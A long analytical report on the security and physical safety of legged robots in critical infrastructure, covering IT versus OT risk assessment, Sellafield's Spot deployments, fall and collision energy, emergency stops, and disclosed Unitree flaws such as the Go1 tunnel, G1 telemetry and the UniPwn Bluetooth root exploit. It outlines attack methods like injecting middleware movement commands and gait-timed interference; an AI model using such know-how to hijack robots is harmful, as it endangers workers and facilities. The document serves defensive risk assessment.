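# Security of humanoid and quadruped robots in critical infrastructure: how risk assessment differs from that for IT assets

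## Legged robots, critical infrastructure and the usual way of assessing IT risk

The two common kinds of legged robot are the humanoid, which has two legs and usually two arms, and the quadruped, which has four legs and stands about as high as a large dog. Both are embodied AI, an AI system that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. Factories, power companies and at least one nuclear site now use them, mostly to inspect equipment and move parts.

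Some of those users run critical infrastructure, meaning facilities and services whose loss would seriously harm public safety, the economy or national security, such as power, water, transport and nuclear sites. Their security staff already have a routine for assessing the risk of a new computer. It was developed for IT assets, which are devices or programs whose purpose is to store, process or send information, such as laptops and servers. A robot contains several computers, so an IT department may well list it as an IT asset, but it also weighs tens of kilograms and walks around next to the equipment.

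### The parts of a robot, and one command

In a survey of 89 studies, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, divide a humanoid into seven layers. The bottom layer consists of the motors, joints and frame. The second consists of the sensors, which are cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and instruments that register tilt. The third, a data-processing layer, runs the fast control loops that keep the machine upright. The fourth is the middleware, the messaging software through which the robot's programs exchange data. The top three are a decision-making layer that plans, an application layer for the particular job, and a social layer for dealing with people. A quadruped has much the same parts, though people talk to it less. The equipment outside the body usually includes a phone or tablet app, a radio link, and the maker's cloud, which sends software updates and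 may collect telemetry, the data a device sends automatically to its maker or operator.

Suppose an operator at a substation wants a quadruped to photograph a gauge on a transformer. The operator taps the transformer on a map in an app, which sends the request to the robot over Wi-Fi, or over the internet to the maker's cloud, which relays it. The robot's main computer, typically a small Linux machine, should check who sent the request. A planning program then finds the transformer on a stored map, works out the robot's position from its lidar and cameras, and picks a route. If the operator had typed the request in words, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions in words into robot movements, might do some of this. The planner then posts a short message on the robot's middleware, equivalent to "forward at 0.8 metres per second, turn slightly left", and any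 program that subscribes to movement messages receives it. Many robots use ROS 2 for this, a free set of robot software that passes messages using the DDS standard.

One subscriber is the locomotion program. It reads the angle of each joint and the tilt of the body many times a second, and calculates where each leg must go next for the robot to reach that speed without falling. A typical quadruped has twelve motors, three per leg. A small controller at each motor converts the target angle into electric current, which moves the leg. Sensors in the joint then report the new angle, and the loop repeats.

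An attacker who can post a movement message therefore doesn't need to know how to make a robot walk, because the locomotion program handles balance regardless of who sent the command. Surve and colleagues cite work on this weakness, the injection of unauthorised commands through ROS and DDS. The earlier links in the chain are ordinary networked software, and Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) identifies credentials, cloud services and update channels as the likely targets. The later links are less familiar to IT departments because timing matters there as much as content. A half-second freeze is an annoyance on a laptop, but if a robot's locomotion program freezes for that long in mid-stride, the robot may fall on somebody.

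### How far adoption has gone

No agreed count of humanoids exists. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, put shipments in the first half of 2026 at more than 22,000. Its rival IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026), while TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gave about 19,100. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap. The humanoids Counterpoint discusses include the Galbot S1, a two-armed machine on wheels, so some of the units in these totals probably do not walk.

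The number of humanoid robots is clearly growing. Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). For all of 2025, it had counted 16,000 installations (Counterpoint Research, *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*), and Omdia had counted a little over 13,000 shipments (cited in Fortune, 2026).

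Most of these machines work outside critical infrastructure. By Counterpoint's count for the first half of 2026, over 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of AI training data, about 19% to service and guidance work, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing. Factories and warehouses worldwide therefore received roughly 4,000 humanoids. TechNode's figures put over 70% of shipments under "industrial and commercial" use, which is hard to reconcile with Counterpoint's split unless "commercial" includes entertainment, such as performances at trade fairs. DIGITIMES attributes the growth in the third quarter mainly to shops, theme parks and public venues.

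Quadrupeds are further along, with about 35,000 shipped in the first half of 2026. About 40% of them, some 14,000, went to industrial uses, according to Yicai Global's *Industrial-Grade Robodogs Make Up 40% of Global Shipments in First Half*. Around a fifth of all shipments were medium or large machines, which mostly inspect industrial sites, power facilities and mines and can carry thermal cameras and gas detectors. Peng (彭, 2026), in *中国四足机器人，再现无人机的全球统治力*, reports that 46,000 quadrupeds shipped in all of 2025, more than nine in ten of them from Chinese firms. At Western sites, however, SemiAnalysis finds that the American firm Boston Dynamics leads deployments, while the Chinese maker Unitree concentrates on Chinese industry and has become popular in Western research laboratories.

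Robots that have been delivered to customers may still be on trial. BMW's humanoid programme, for example, still seems to be a pilot. eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* described it in June 2026 as testing, at Spartanburg in South Carolina and Leipzig in Germany. The security company Recorded Future, in *Hacking Embodied AI*, takes a different view. BMW credits a humanoid, the Figure 02, with helping to build more than 30,000 cars, and Recorded Future takes this as a sign that robots are leaving the pilot stage. The logistics company GXO has a better claim to routine use. It and the robot maker Agility Robotics call their 2024 partnership the first formal commercial deployment of humanoids, though that is the companies' own label. In China, groups of AgiBot's G2 robots work on production lines with Longcheer, an electronics firm, and Joyson, which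 makes car parts. Galbot has announced only a successful test at the battery maker CATL. Sellafield, the British nuclear site, sends in quadrupeds to spare people exposure.

Power grids have the largest plans. Lin (林, 2026) reports in *电网引入具身智能，机器人上岗解放高危人力还有多远* that China's State Grid intends to buy 8,500 machines for about 6.8 billion yuan: 5,000 quadrupeds, 500 humanoids for work on live lines and 3,000 two-armed inspection robots. China Southern Power Grid signed an agreement with Unitree in September 2026. By its own figures, robots at one bureau in Guangzhou recognise faults with over 90% accuracy and have taken over more than 80% of repetitive manual inspection. Industry insiders cited in Lin's November article, *机器人投入电力现场*, were more cautious, saying that the sector was still at the stage of small trials and that large-scale use was some years away. Quadrupeds therefore do routine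 inspection rounds at some sites, but using robots to open cabinets, throw switches and work on live lines is still experimental.

### The IT method, worked on a laptop

Versions of the usual method for assessing IT risk appear in guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and in the international standard ISO/IEC 27005. The assessor lists the organisation's assets and rates how much harm would follow if each lost confidentiality (someone reads the data), integrity (someone alters it) or availability (nobody can use it). The assessor then lists what might go wrong, gives each event a likelihood and an impact, often from 1 to 5, and multiplies the two. Managers treat the risks above some threshold and formally accept the rest.

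A maintenance planner's laptop at a water company, for example, holds drawings of pumping stations, so confidentiality rates 4. Integrity rates 3, since a false maintenance record could cause trouble before anyone noticed. Availability rates only 2, because the company keeps spare laptops. The company accepts any risk that scores 6 or less.

| Event | Likelihood | Impact | Risk | Treatment | Risk afterwards |
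|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the laptop and reads the disk | 3 | 4 | 12 | Encrypt the disk, which cuts impact to 1 | 3 |
| Ransomware arrives by email and locks the files | 4 | 2 | 8 | Filter email, which cuts likelihood to 2 | 4 |
| An intruder with a stolen password alters a record | 2 | 3 | 6 | None | 6 |

This works reasonably well for laptops. The company rightly spends on encryption first, and a named manager formally accepts the remaining risk. The scores are less precise than they look, however. They are ranks, so a risk of 12 is worse than a risk of 6 but not necessarily twice as bad. The likelihoods come from judgement and past incidents. Many teams also use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a published flaw from 0 to 10 but not how likely anyone is to exploit it.

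An assessor who adds a robot to the same spreadsheet might list the event "an intruder walks it into a technician" and judge it very unlikely but very bad, with a likelihood of 1, an impact of 5 and so a risk of 5. By the company's own rule, the manager accepts this risk without treatment, and it ranks below the altered maintenance record. A careful organisation avoids this by sending every event with an impact of 5 to a separate review. But that works only if somebody has thought of injury as an impact, and the three headings of confidentiality, integrity and availability do not prompt anyone to. The likelihood score is also shaky, because it rests on a lack of recorded attacks. When Surve and colleagues wrote in 2025, no major cyberattack on a humanoid had been publicly documented.

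### What changes with operational technology

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical processes, such as valves, breakers and turbines. Assessors put physical safety and continuity of service first, and usually put confidentiality last. Locking an account after five wrong passwords protects a laptop, but on the console of an overheating boiler it could keep the operator from cooling it down. An IT team installs an urgent software update the same day, whereas a plant may wait months for the next planned shutdown because the update could stop the process.

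OT assessors also tend to start with the worst physical outcome and work back to the computers that could cause it. To do this, they distinguish hazards from threats, which IT staff often conflate. A hazard is a source of possible physical harm, whether or not anyone intends it, such as a live conductor, a tank under pressure or a heavy machine on thin legs. A threat is a person or group who might deliberately cause harm, or the way they would do it. The same hazard can hurt people because of a worn bearing or an intruder, but the risk has to be calculated differently in each case. Engineers can estimate how often bearings fail, but an intruder has no failure rate, can wait for the worst moment, and can disable the alarm and the brake together.

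Engineers guard against hazards by defining a safe state, the condition a machine should enter when something goes wrong so that it harms nobody. This is easy for a fixed robot arm, because an emergency stop traditionally cuts power to the motors at once and the brakes then hold the arm in place. A legged robot stays upright because its software keeps correcting its balance, so an emergency stop may make it fall to the floor, onto a person or against live equipment. Liang Shouyu, who heads an AI research centre at China Southern Power Grid, told Lin that robots in remote substations would have to get up by themselves after a fall and keep clear of live parts. Liang said people could not rescue each robot by remote control when hundreds or thousands were running at once.

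Operational technology (OT) practice therefore suits a robot better than IT risk assessment does, but it mostly assumes that equipment stays in place. Engineers can fence off a turbine, divide a plant's network into zones and guard the links between them. A quadruped carries a radio and cameras from one zone to the next, which also makes confidentiality a higher priority than it usually is in OT. The robot may receive software updates from a maker on another continent, and the site may not own it, since makers outside China mostly rent out their quadrupeds, according to Peng.

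Surve and colleagues conclude that existing frameworks don't fit these robots. They argue that IT classifications miss the physical actions that a compromised program can cause, and that industrial control frameworks miss mobility, AI decision-making and contact with people. They were proposing a new model, so they had some reason to find fault with the existing ones. Their description of a humanoid as an asset without a perimeter also fits a robot in a hospital corridor better than a quadruped behind a substation fence. Still, they found that few of the studies they reviewed followed an attack from one layer of the robot into another, which should worry anyone who assesses a robot as a single item in a list.

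Even work on robots is split between the two ways of thinking. Recorded Future's table of business risks from insecure robots has five rows: disruption, lost competitive advantage, brand damage, fraud and legal failure. Injury has no row of its own. Safety incidents appear only as a cause of legal failure, rated medium risk, although the accompanying text does foresee a hijacked robot hurting someone. Liang starts from the hazard, warning that an out-of-control robot in a substation could wreck costly equipment or cause an electric shock, but treats this as a reliability problem and doesn't consider an attacker. An operator buying a quadruped needs one assessment that covers both security and physical safety. This might be the IT method with injury added, the OT method already used for breakers and turbines, or a new method that neither department has yet. It would be much easier to choose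 between these by testing them on particular robots with known flaws at real sites than by arguing from definitions.

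## Robot dogs at Sellafield and the hazards of a machine that moves

Sellafield, a nuclear site on the coast of north-west England, generated electricity until 2003. The state-owned company that runs it, Sellafield Ltd, is now dismantling the plant and dealing with the waste, which will take decades. Much of that work involves finding out what is in rooms where people can spend very little time. The company uses Spot, a quadruped robot made by Boston Dynamics, for this task. Createc, a local engineering firm, fits the robot with radiation sensors and other instruments.

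### What the robots do there

Trials began in 2021 with three days at Calder Hall, an old power station on the site, according to Sellafield Ltd's *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?* Later that year, Spot was first used in a radioactive area. Sellafield Ltd's *Robotics in the Spot-light* reported that the robot wore a protective suit and made laser scans and gamma-ray images. In 2023/24 the company sent a Spot into a C5 area, its label for a highly radioactive space that workers enter only in full protective equipment.

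Sellafield's robot dogs mostly inspect and measure. Spot repeats inspection rounds and builds 3D maps. With a gamma camera on its back, it also shows where radiation comes from in previously inaccessible places, according to Sellafield Ltd's *2023/24 Annual Research and Development Review*. Caithness Business' *Sellafield Robots Leading An Evolution In Nuclear Decommissioning* also reports waste sorting and a live-streamed inspection at Calder Hall, where asbestos keeps people out of some areas.

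The company also wants to use the robot for physical tasks such as swabbing surfaces for contamination. In February 2026 Sellafield Ltd's *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield* described a trial in which an operator moved a hand controller and Spot's arm copied the motion, wiping a surface and collecting blue chalk that stood in for contamination. Staff take hundreds of such swabs by hand every day, so the robot could save a lot of manual work, but the evidence so far is one successful demonstration with chalk.

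The best figures on labour come from Paul Lupton, a Sellafield operator quoted by Whitehaven News. Before Spot, two operators entered the cell in air-fed suits, supported by up to seven other people, and an hour's work could take four hours to prepare. If all nine stayed for the whole job, that is up to 45 hours of labour for one hour in the cell. Spot also works for about an hour before it needs recharging. According to the same report, the robot halved the project's predicted costs. These are the site's own figures for one kind of job, and they leave out the people who maintain the robot. Sellafield Ltd gives no figure for the radiation dose avoided, so outsiders cannot estimate the reduction in exposure.

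In March 2025 Sellafield Ltd announced that operators had driven Spot from outside the licensed site for the first time, over a secure network with live video. IET's *Robot dogs could help decommission Sellafield nuclear plant after successful trials* placed the operators in a science park about eight miles away, and World Nuclear News' *Remotely operated robot deployed at Sellafield* reported that the robot was in a non-critical area. The company plans to make the robots part of routine operations, extend off-site control to other machines, and link the robots' data with the plant's information systems. Its next steps also include "strengthening cyber security", which doesn't mean security is weak today. Public sources describe the deployment's benefits in much more detail than its defences, though a nuclear site has good reason to keep those details private.

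Dounreay, a nuclear site in the north of Scotland, used Spot in a similar way in 2023. Over five days, two of the robots mapped a four-storey cell that had been shut for 25 years, climbing several flights of stairs in the dark. According to *Robot proves itself in Dounreay radioactive area*, a team of 12 supported the trials, and the site's joiners first built a wooden copy of the cell entrance so the operators could practise. A fall there would have interrupted a well-staffed trial. A fall would be a harder problem for China Southern Power Grid, because it might be some time before anyone reached a remote substation to pick the robot up.

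### What the nuclear regulator asks for

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) supports the use of these robots. ONR's *Innovative use of robots and unmanned aerial vehicles at Sellafield* (2023) notes that by 2030 the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body that owns the site, wants to halve the number of high-hazard jobs that people do directly. ONR set up a programme of early discussions with Sellafield about its expectations, and its lead on robotics said the discussions had overcome "a number of perceived blockers".

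British nuclear law mostly sets goals and leaves the operator to show how it meets them, usually in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable. Sellafield Ltd's *Teaching a new dog nuclear tricks* says that technology must undergo rigorous testing before the site deploys it. In its policy on AI, ONR (2024) applies the same principles to AI as to any other technology, and holds the operator legally accountable even if a supplier does part of the work. How much the operator must explain depends on what the AI is for. Where conventional measures already control the risk, the operator need only show that a failure of the AI could not compromise safety or security. If the AI itself performs a critical function, ONR expects much more. When ONR wrote the policy, no civil nuclear site used AI for such a function.

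ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) restates the underlying test that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". In British practice, this means an operator keeps reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The water company's cut-off score would not satisfy this test, because the risk of the robot walking into a technician would still need treatment if a cheap precaution were available.

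The 2026 report also suggests extra protective measures during the first period of operation, while people are still learning how a new system fails. It cites research that has found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, although combining AI with conventional technology looks more promising. The report isn't a formal regulatory position, and it concerns software that examines weld radiographs and nuclear waste, not walking robots. A person usually steers Spot at Sellafield, so only part of the report applies there. The 2024 test, which requires showing that a failure cannot cause harm, does work well for a robot, provided that "failure" includes an intruder deliberately misusing the machine.

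### The physical hazards, with some numbers

Collision is the easiest hazard to quantify. A moving robot's kinetic energy is half its mass times its speed squared. Boston Dynamics lists Spot at about 33 kg with a top speed of 1.6 metres per second, which gives about 42 joules. In *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, Sabouri (2026) uses the example of a 50 kg robot moving at 3 metres per second, which has 225 joules. That is about the energy of a 15 kg weight dropped from 1.5 metres, and Sabouri considers it enough to cause severe injury.

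The energy of a fall is mass times gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) times the height the centre of mass drops. Unitree lists its G1 humanoid at about 35 kg and 1.32 metres tall, while Figure lists the Figure 02, which BMW has tried, at about 70 kg and 1.68 metres. The calculation below assumes the centre of mass starts at half the standing height and drops all the way to the floor, which slightly overstates the energy because a robot's body has some thickness.

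| Event | Calculation | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Spot walks into something at top speed | ½ × 33 × 1.6² | 42 J |
| Sabouri's example quadruped does the same | ½ × 50 × 3² | 225 J |
| A Unitree G1 falls over | 35 × 9.81 × 0.66 | 227 J |
| A Figure 02 falls over | 70 × 9.81 × 0.84 | 577 J |
| Spot falls 3 metres down a stairwell | 33 × 9.81 × 3 | 971 J |

A humanoid that topples over from a standstill therefore releases several times the energy of a Spot walking at full speed. Spot is most dangerous on stairs. Nobody should stand at the bottom while it is on them, even though it would lose much of those 971 joules on the steps if it fell.

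Injury depends on stopping distance as well as energy. The average force is the energy divided by the stopping distance, so 42 joules absorbed over 2 centimetres is about 2,100 newtons, roughly the weight of 210 kg, while over 10 centimetres it is a fifth of that. A collision is therefore more dangerous for someone whose shin is against a wall than for someone who can step back. Energy also depends on speed, which is limited in software. An operator who limits Spot to half a metre per second cuts the energy to about 4 joules, but an intruder who removes the limit increases it tenfold. The reliability of a safety calculation based on the lower speed therefore depends on how well that setting is protected.

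Spot's battery is also a fire hazard. It stores about 0.6 kilowatt-hours, or 2 million joules, some 50,000 times the robot's kinetic energy at its fastest walk. A crushed or overcharged lithium-ion battery cell can heat up until it ignites the cells next to it, and the smoke is toxic. In a contaminated room the smoke could also carry radioactive dust, and a fire crew would need air-fed suits, which the robot was supposed to make unnecessary. Lupton said that the robot stays inside the cell between jobs. If it also charges there, the charger and its control software belong in the fire assessment.

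A stationary robot can also do harm. Spot is about 1.1 metres long and half a metre wide, so it could largely block a narrow corridor or stair. Two people can normally drag it aside, but even a short delay matters during an evacuation, with smoke or an alarm and people in bulky suits. An intruder could time the blockage to coincide with one.

Near live or pressurised equipment, a robot can cause harm by releasing energy the equipment already holds. A robot that enters the air gap around a high-voltage conductor can set off an arc without touching it, and one that falls might break a small pipe or a gauge fitting. Robots with arms can do more damage. Sellafield Ltd lists "size reduction", the industry's term for cutting things up, among Spot's abilities. An intruder who controls a robot with a cutting tool can choose what it cuts.

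The robot's radio transmitter may disturb old, sensitive instruments nearby, while thick concrete, other equipment or deliberate jamming can cut the robot off from its operator. If it loses contact, the robot may stop where it is, sit down or try to walk back, depending on a setting chosen beforehand, and each of these responses could be wrong somewhere on the site.

The loss of an inspection can also harm people, although it looks the least like a physical hazard. Dounreay's team collected radiation readings to plan how workers would later dismantle the cell. A missing map would delay that work, but if a fault or an intruder altered the map so that a hot spot looked clean, a worker might walk into it months later, when nobody would connect the exposure with the robot. ONR also notes that staff who rely on an AI system may gradually lose the skill to do the job without it. An assessor who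 considered only confidentiality, integrity and availability would probably identify the lost link and the altered map, but might score them only as an interrupted service and an incorrect record.

### Why switching it off doesn't make it safe

When an emergency stop cuts power to a legged robot, the way it falls depends on what it was doing at the time. A standing quadruped folds at the legs, but one in mid-stride may also pitch forwards or sideways. A humanoid has further to fall and a smaller base to balance on.

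A quadruped is closest to a safe state when it is lying on a flat floor with its motors off. Getting there takes a second or two, working software and a flat surface. Boston Dynamics' Spot has one stop that cuts motor power immediately and another that lets the robot settle first. Neither stop suits every location. The robot should probably finish a flight of stairs before stopping, and it should back away from a live conductor before lying down. In an escape route, it should keep moving until it is out of the way. A site could define a different safe state for each area, but the robot would then have to know where it was, and an attacker who can falsify its position could make it choose the wrong one.

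Security makes the choice harder because the gentle stop depends on joint sensors and control software that an intruder may already have taken over. A simple relay that cuts the power doesn't depend on them, but it drops the robot wherever it is. A reasonable compromise is a small separate controller, with no network connection, that signals the robot to sit and then cuts the power after a few seconds whether or not it has sat. This limits how long an intruder can keep the robot moving, though the intruder may still have chosen where it stops. The stop signal also needs protection, since a stranger who can send it can make the robot fall, a weakness discussed later in the case of the Ghost Robotics Vision 60. A draft international standard for legged robots may eventually define an acceptable stop.

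### How good the evidence on gait, delay and workload is

Sabouri's survey, from the University of Genoa, is the fullest attempt so far to describe how attacks on remotely operated quadrupeds differ from attacks on other robots. One difference is that a quadruped takes less force to bring down while a leg is in the air, because fewer feet support its body. An attacker could learn the rhythm of the steps from a video feed and time the interference to match. The survey cites a 2024 experiment in which Shi and colleagues used small disturbances to make advanced walking controllers fail. They combined false commands, false sensor readings and physical pushes, which worked where single kinds of attack had not.

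The claim about delay is weaker. Sabouri writes that a communication delay of 50 milliseconds can make a quadruped on stairs miss the moment when a foot should take its weight, and fall. Yet the same survey describes delays of 50 to 200 milliseconds as acceptable for steering with a handheld controller. These statements are consistent only if they refer to different links. A robot such as Spot balances using its on-board computer, so a late instruction to turn left delays the turn but doesn't by itself make the robot fall. A delay of 50 milliseconds between the joint sensors and the motors would be far more serious. An assessor should therefore ask which control signals travel by radio. Delay mostly raises the risk of collision if the operator sends only directions, but it also raises the risk of falling if a remote computer places the feet.

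Sabouri argues that the operator of a legged robot has to judge terrain, gait, balance and arm movements all at once, so poor video or nausea from a headset hampers the operator more than it would with a wheeled machine. Sabouri cites a single study to support the comparison, in which people wearing a headset controlled a Unitree quadruped for bomb disposal. Lupton, by contrast, described sitting down in a safe place at Sellafield to do what used to be hard physical work. But he was comparing the job with going into the cell himself, not with driving a wheeled robot, and his was a routine task with a robot that manages its own balance. Both accounts may well be right about the work they describe.

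Sabouri acknowledges that little of the survey's evidence comes from quadrupeds. Only 15 sources receive an A, the grade for peer-reviewed work with tests on quadrupeds. Another 74 are studies of drones, cars and other systems, and 42 are makers' documents, security notices and similar material. These add up to 131, one more than the survey's stated total of 130. Sabouri also says that 52% of the sources apply directly or strongly to quadrupeds, but the 67 papers behind this figure are just the ones that came out of the database search. About one source in nine seems to offer direct evidence. The physics of balance doesn't depend on the survey, and one demonstrated attack proves that an attack is possible, but estimates of how often such attacks would succeed at a working site need better evidence.

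### The robot's risk against the worker's

A risk assessment should compare using a robot with whatever the site would otherwise do. At Sellafield, the alternative is often to send a person in an air-fed suit into a room with radiation, sometimes asbestos, and stairs and clutter that can trip people as well as robots. Sending Spot instead lowers the radiation risk to people and removes most of the collision risk, because nobody is in the cell to be hit. Even a hijacked robot would have few ways to injure someone there directly. The remaining risks are fire, damage to equipment, false readings and the difficulty of retrieving a broken robot.

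That last problem can reduce the benefit. Suppose 100 robot missions replace 100 human entries, and five end with a stranded robot that takes two entries to recover. People then go in ten times instead of 100, which is still a large reduction. The benefit shrinks if staff also send the robot on missions they would never have sent a person on, because it is convenient. Lupton said that taking a single photograph used to be "a major job" and that staff now just use the dog. The extra photographs may be worth having, but they don't replace any human exposure, and each one is another chance for the robot to get stuck. An attacker could also strand several robots at once. Recovery from a sealed cell could usually wait, unless there was a fire.

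The balance of risk and benefit is different where people and robots share a space. World Nuclear News describes Spot working alongside employees at Sellafield. In a corridor or on a factory floor, a robot that saves someone a dull walk offers mostly convenience, while exposing passers-by to a new hazard. The same robot may be easy to justify behind a shield door but need a speed limit, an escort or a barrier outside it.

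Off-site control needs a justification separate from the safety argument for sending a robot into the cell. Most of the reduction in the operator's dose comes from moving them out of the cell to a control room on the site. Moving them another eight miles away reduces the dose very little more, and it adds a route into the robot from outside the fence. There may be good reasons to do it anyway, such as letting a scarce specialist work on several sites in a day.

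## Unitree robots that send data out and can be taken over by Bluetooth

While Sellafield's operators chose to connect Spot to a control room outside the fence, owners of the Go1, a small Unitree quadruped, did not know that their robots had a connection that allowed remote access. Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published the details in March 2025. Over the next year and a half, they and others disclosed worse weaknesses in Unitree's newer quadrupeds and humanoids, including some that let a stranger within Bluetooth range take full control of the robot.

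Many of Unitree's robots are in laboratories, but China Southern Power Grid has also signed an agreement with the company. The published tests, which seem to have used researchers' own robots, are evidence of what an intruder could do at a plant, but nobody has reported such an attack at one.

### The hidden connection in the Go1

The Unitree Go1 started a tunnel service called CloudSail every time it booted, and its documentation did not mention this, according to *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an advisory from the disclosure group Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!). Engineers use tunnel services to maintain equipment at distant sites. A firewall normally blocks connections that begin outside a network and allows those that begin inside. With a tunnel service, a program on the device opens a connection to the internet from inside the network, and traffic can then flow both ways.

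SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reported that anyone with the service's key could open a tunnel to any connected robot and watch its live camera without a further login. Full control also required the password to the small computer inside the robot, but Unitree had shipped the robots with the same default password. Changing it helped little, according to heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover*, because some of the robot's own scripts relied on it. CyberInsider's *Remote access backdoor discovered in Chinese robot dog Unitree Go1* reported that the tunnel was in all three versions of the robot, from the $2,500 Air to the $8,500 Edu, which Unitree aimed at research institutions.

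Makris and Finisterre owned Go1s and confirmed the flaw on each other's robots, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). The service's records listed 1,919 devices that had connected at some point, but only two were still active, and those may have been the researchers' own. The total does not measure how many robots were hacked. Robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon could have been vulnerable at some time.

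Unitree withdrew the key two days after the researchers went public. In a statement reproduced in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, the company confirmed the vulnerability and said that hackers had "illegally obtained the management key" of an outside company's service. It later said that it had shut the service down completely, that newer models had a more secure version, and that such services were common on robots. Withdrawing the key protected every Go1 at once without owners having to do anything, but the tunnel program remained on the robots, so AHA! advised owners to disable it in case Unitree issued another key.

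Nobody has established whether Unitree meant to spy on its customers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, called the tunnel an intentional breach of national security. Makris told Axios that he could not rule out "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". The researchers also found an unfinished payment page for the tunnel, which would fit a plan to sell remote access as a feature, though they wondered whether the page was just an excuse. Intent matters when a government decides whether to trust a supplier, which is also an issue in the United States ban on new foreign-made robots. It matters less to a plant operator, because the tunnel lets in the same people whether it was left in by mistake or built for spying.

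The published severity scores were moderate. AHA! gave the flaw 6.1 out of 10, and heise online reported 6.6, which is also what the standard formula gives for AHA!'s own ratings. The score is this low partly because an attacker needed the key, although two hobbyists with a pair of cheap robots had obtained it.

### What the G1 sent every 300 seconds

A robot may also send data out without anyone breaking in. On 9 September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025, *Cybersecurity AI*) recorded ten minutes of telemetry from Unitree's G1 humanoid by copying the data inside the robot just before its software encrypted them. The G1 sent a report of about 4.6 kilobytes every 300 seconds, so the recording can contain only two or three reports. Each report included battery voltages and temperatures, the tilt of the body, the torque and temperature of every joint, the load on the computer,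 and which functions were active.

The claim that the G1 sends out audio, video and maps is an inference. Its microphones, camera and lidar publish continuous streams on its internal messaging system, and its software includes a component for sending video to a cloud service. The robot was therefore able to send recordings of its surroundings to a remote server, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that their limited inspection "didn't allow us to confirm" that it did.

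Their own summary is less careful and refers to the robot "continuously exfiltrating multi-modal sensor and service-state telemetry". *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), a longer report on the same machine, goes further and lists audio and video among the data the G1 transmits. *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, is better worded, stating that the data "could potentially include" sound, images and spatial information.

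At one 4.6-kilobyte report every 300 seconds, the G1 would send about 1.3 megabytes a day. The recorded reports cannot have carried video, because even a single photograph at the camera's full resolution would not normally fit into one. However, the paper also gives a rate of 1.03 megabits per second for the same connection. That rate would be enough for low-quality video and, if sustained, would add up to about 11 gigabytes a day, more than 8,000 times as much. Perhaps the higher figure describes a short burst, or traffic that the recording missed. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which matters more than anything else in the telemetry findings because it leaves open whether the robot could be sending video.

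A site that owns a G1 could settle much of this itself by logging at the router how much data the robot sends over a week of normal work. Encryption hides the content of the traffic but not its volume. A megabyte or two a day would be consistent with Unitree's account, while gigabytes a day would need an explanation.

Speech is harder to rule out this way, because a 4.6-kilobyte report could hold several hundred words of text. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also found that the robot's chat program kept a separate connection open to another server without checking that server's identity. They say this connection could carry transcripts of conversations. A cloud-based voice assistant has to send data when someone talks to it, so the open question is whether the G1 also sends data when nobody is addressing it.

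Unitree replied that its robots work offline by default and send only serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the customer's own region, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025). Most of what the researchers recorded looks like health status. They also found that the G1 contacted its servers within five seconds of starting up, which is compatible with Unitree's reply if "offline by default" means that the robot sends nothing until an owner connects it to the internet. However, the paper contradicts Unitree on the servers, describing them as Chinese infrastructure. Even if the servers are in Singapore, that doesn't settle who can obtain the data, because Unitree is a Chinese company.

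The researchers argue that the transmissions breach European privacy law because the robot sends data without notifying users or getting their consent. That law covers personal data, and the temperature of a knee joint isn't obviously personal. The legal argument would be much stronger if someone showed that the robot transmits recordings of voices or images of faces.

Víctor Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, a robot security company, and the paper ends by recommending AI-powered defences of the kind the company develops. In one experiment, the team ran the company's AI agent on the G1's computer. The agent listed the robot's connections and tried to log in to Unitree's servers, which refused anonymous access. The team then prepared a login with the robot's credentials but did not use it. The experiment showed that a hijacked humanoid can run hacking tools, as any Linux computer can,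 but the team did not break into Unitree's cloud.

The commercial interest is a reason to read the conclusions carefully, but it doesn't invalidate the recorded reports. The paper also calls the G1's security the most mature the team had seen in a commercial robot, which a company trying to frighten customers would be unlikely to write. Its comparison table even lists the G1 as having no hardcoded secrets, although a few pages earlier the paper describes secret keys hardcoded in every unit.

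### UniPwn and the shared Bluetooth key

Those keys were part of a more dangerous problem. A new Unitree robot needs the name and password of the local Wi-Fi network, which the owner's phone sends over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link. On 20 September 2025, Makris and Finisterre published UniPwn, an attack on this set-up process that gives root access, meaning full control of the robot's computer. It worked on the Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and the G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum knew of no earlier major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

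UniPwn exploited three ordinary security mistakes. Unitree had encrypted the Bluetooth messages with the same key on every robot, so anyone who extracted it from one machine could communicate with all of them. Makris had posted the keys online in July. The robots also lacked proper authentication and accepted anyone who could use the shared key as an authorised user. Finally, the robot passed the network details to its operating system without checking that they were only a name and a password, so an attacker could hide a command there and the robot would run it with full privileges.

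The published demonstration only restarted the robot. Makris said an intruder could instead plant a program that stole data and stopped the owner from installing new firmware, the software built into the robot. Firmware updates, the usual remedy, would then be unreliable because the owner might believe an update had worked when it hadn't.

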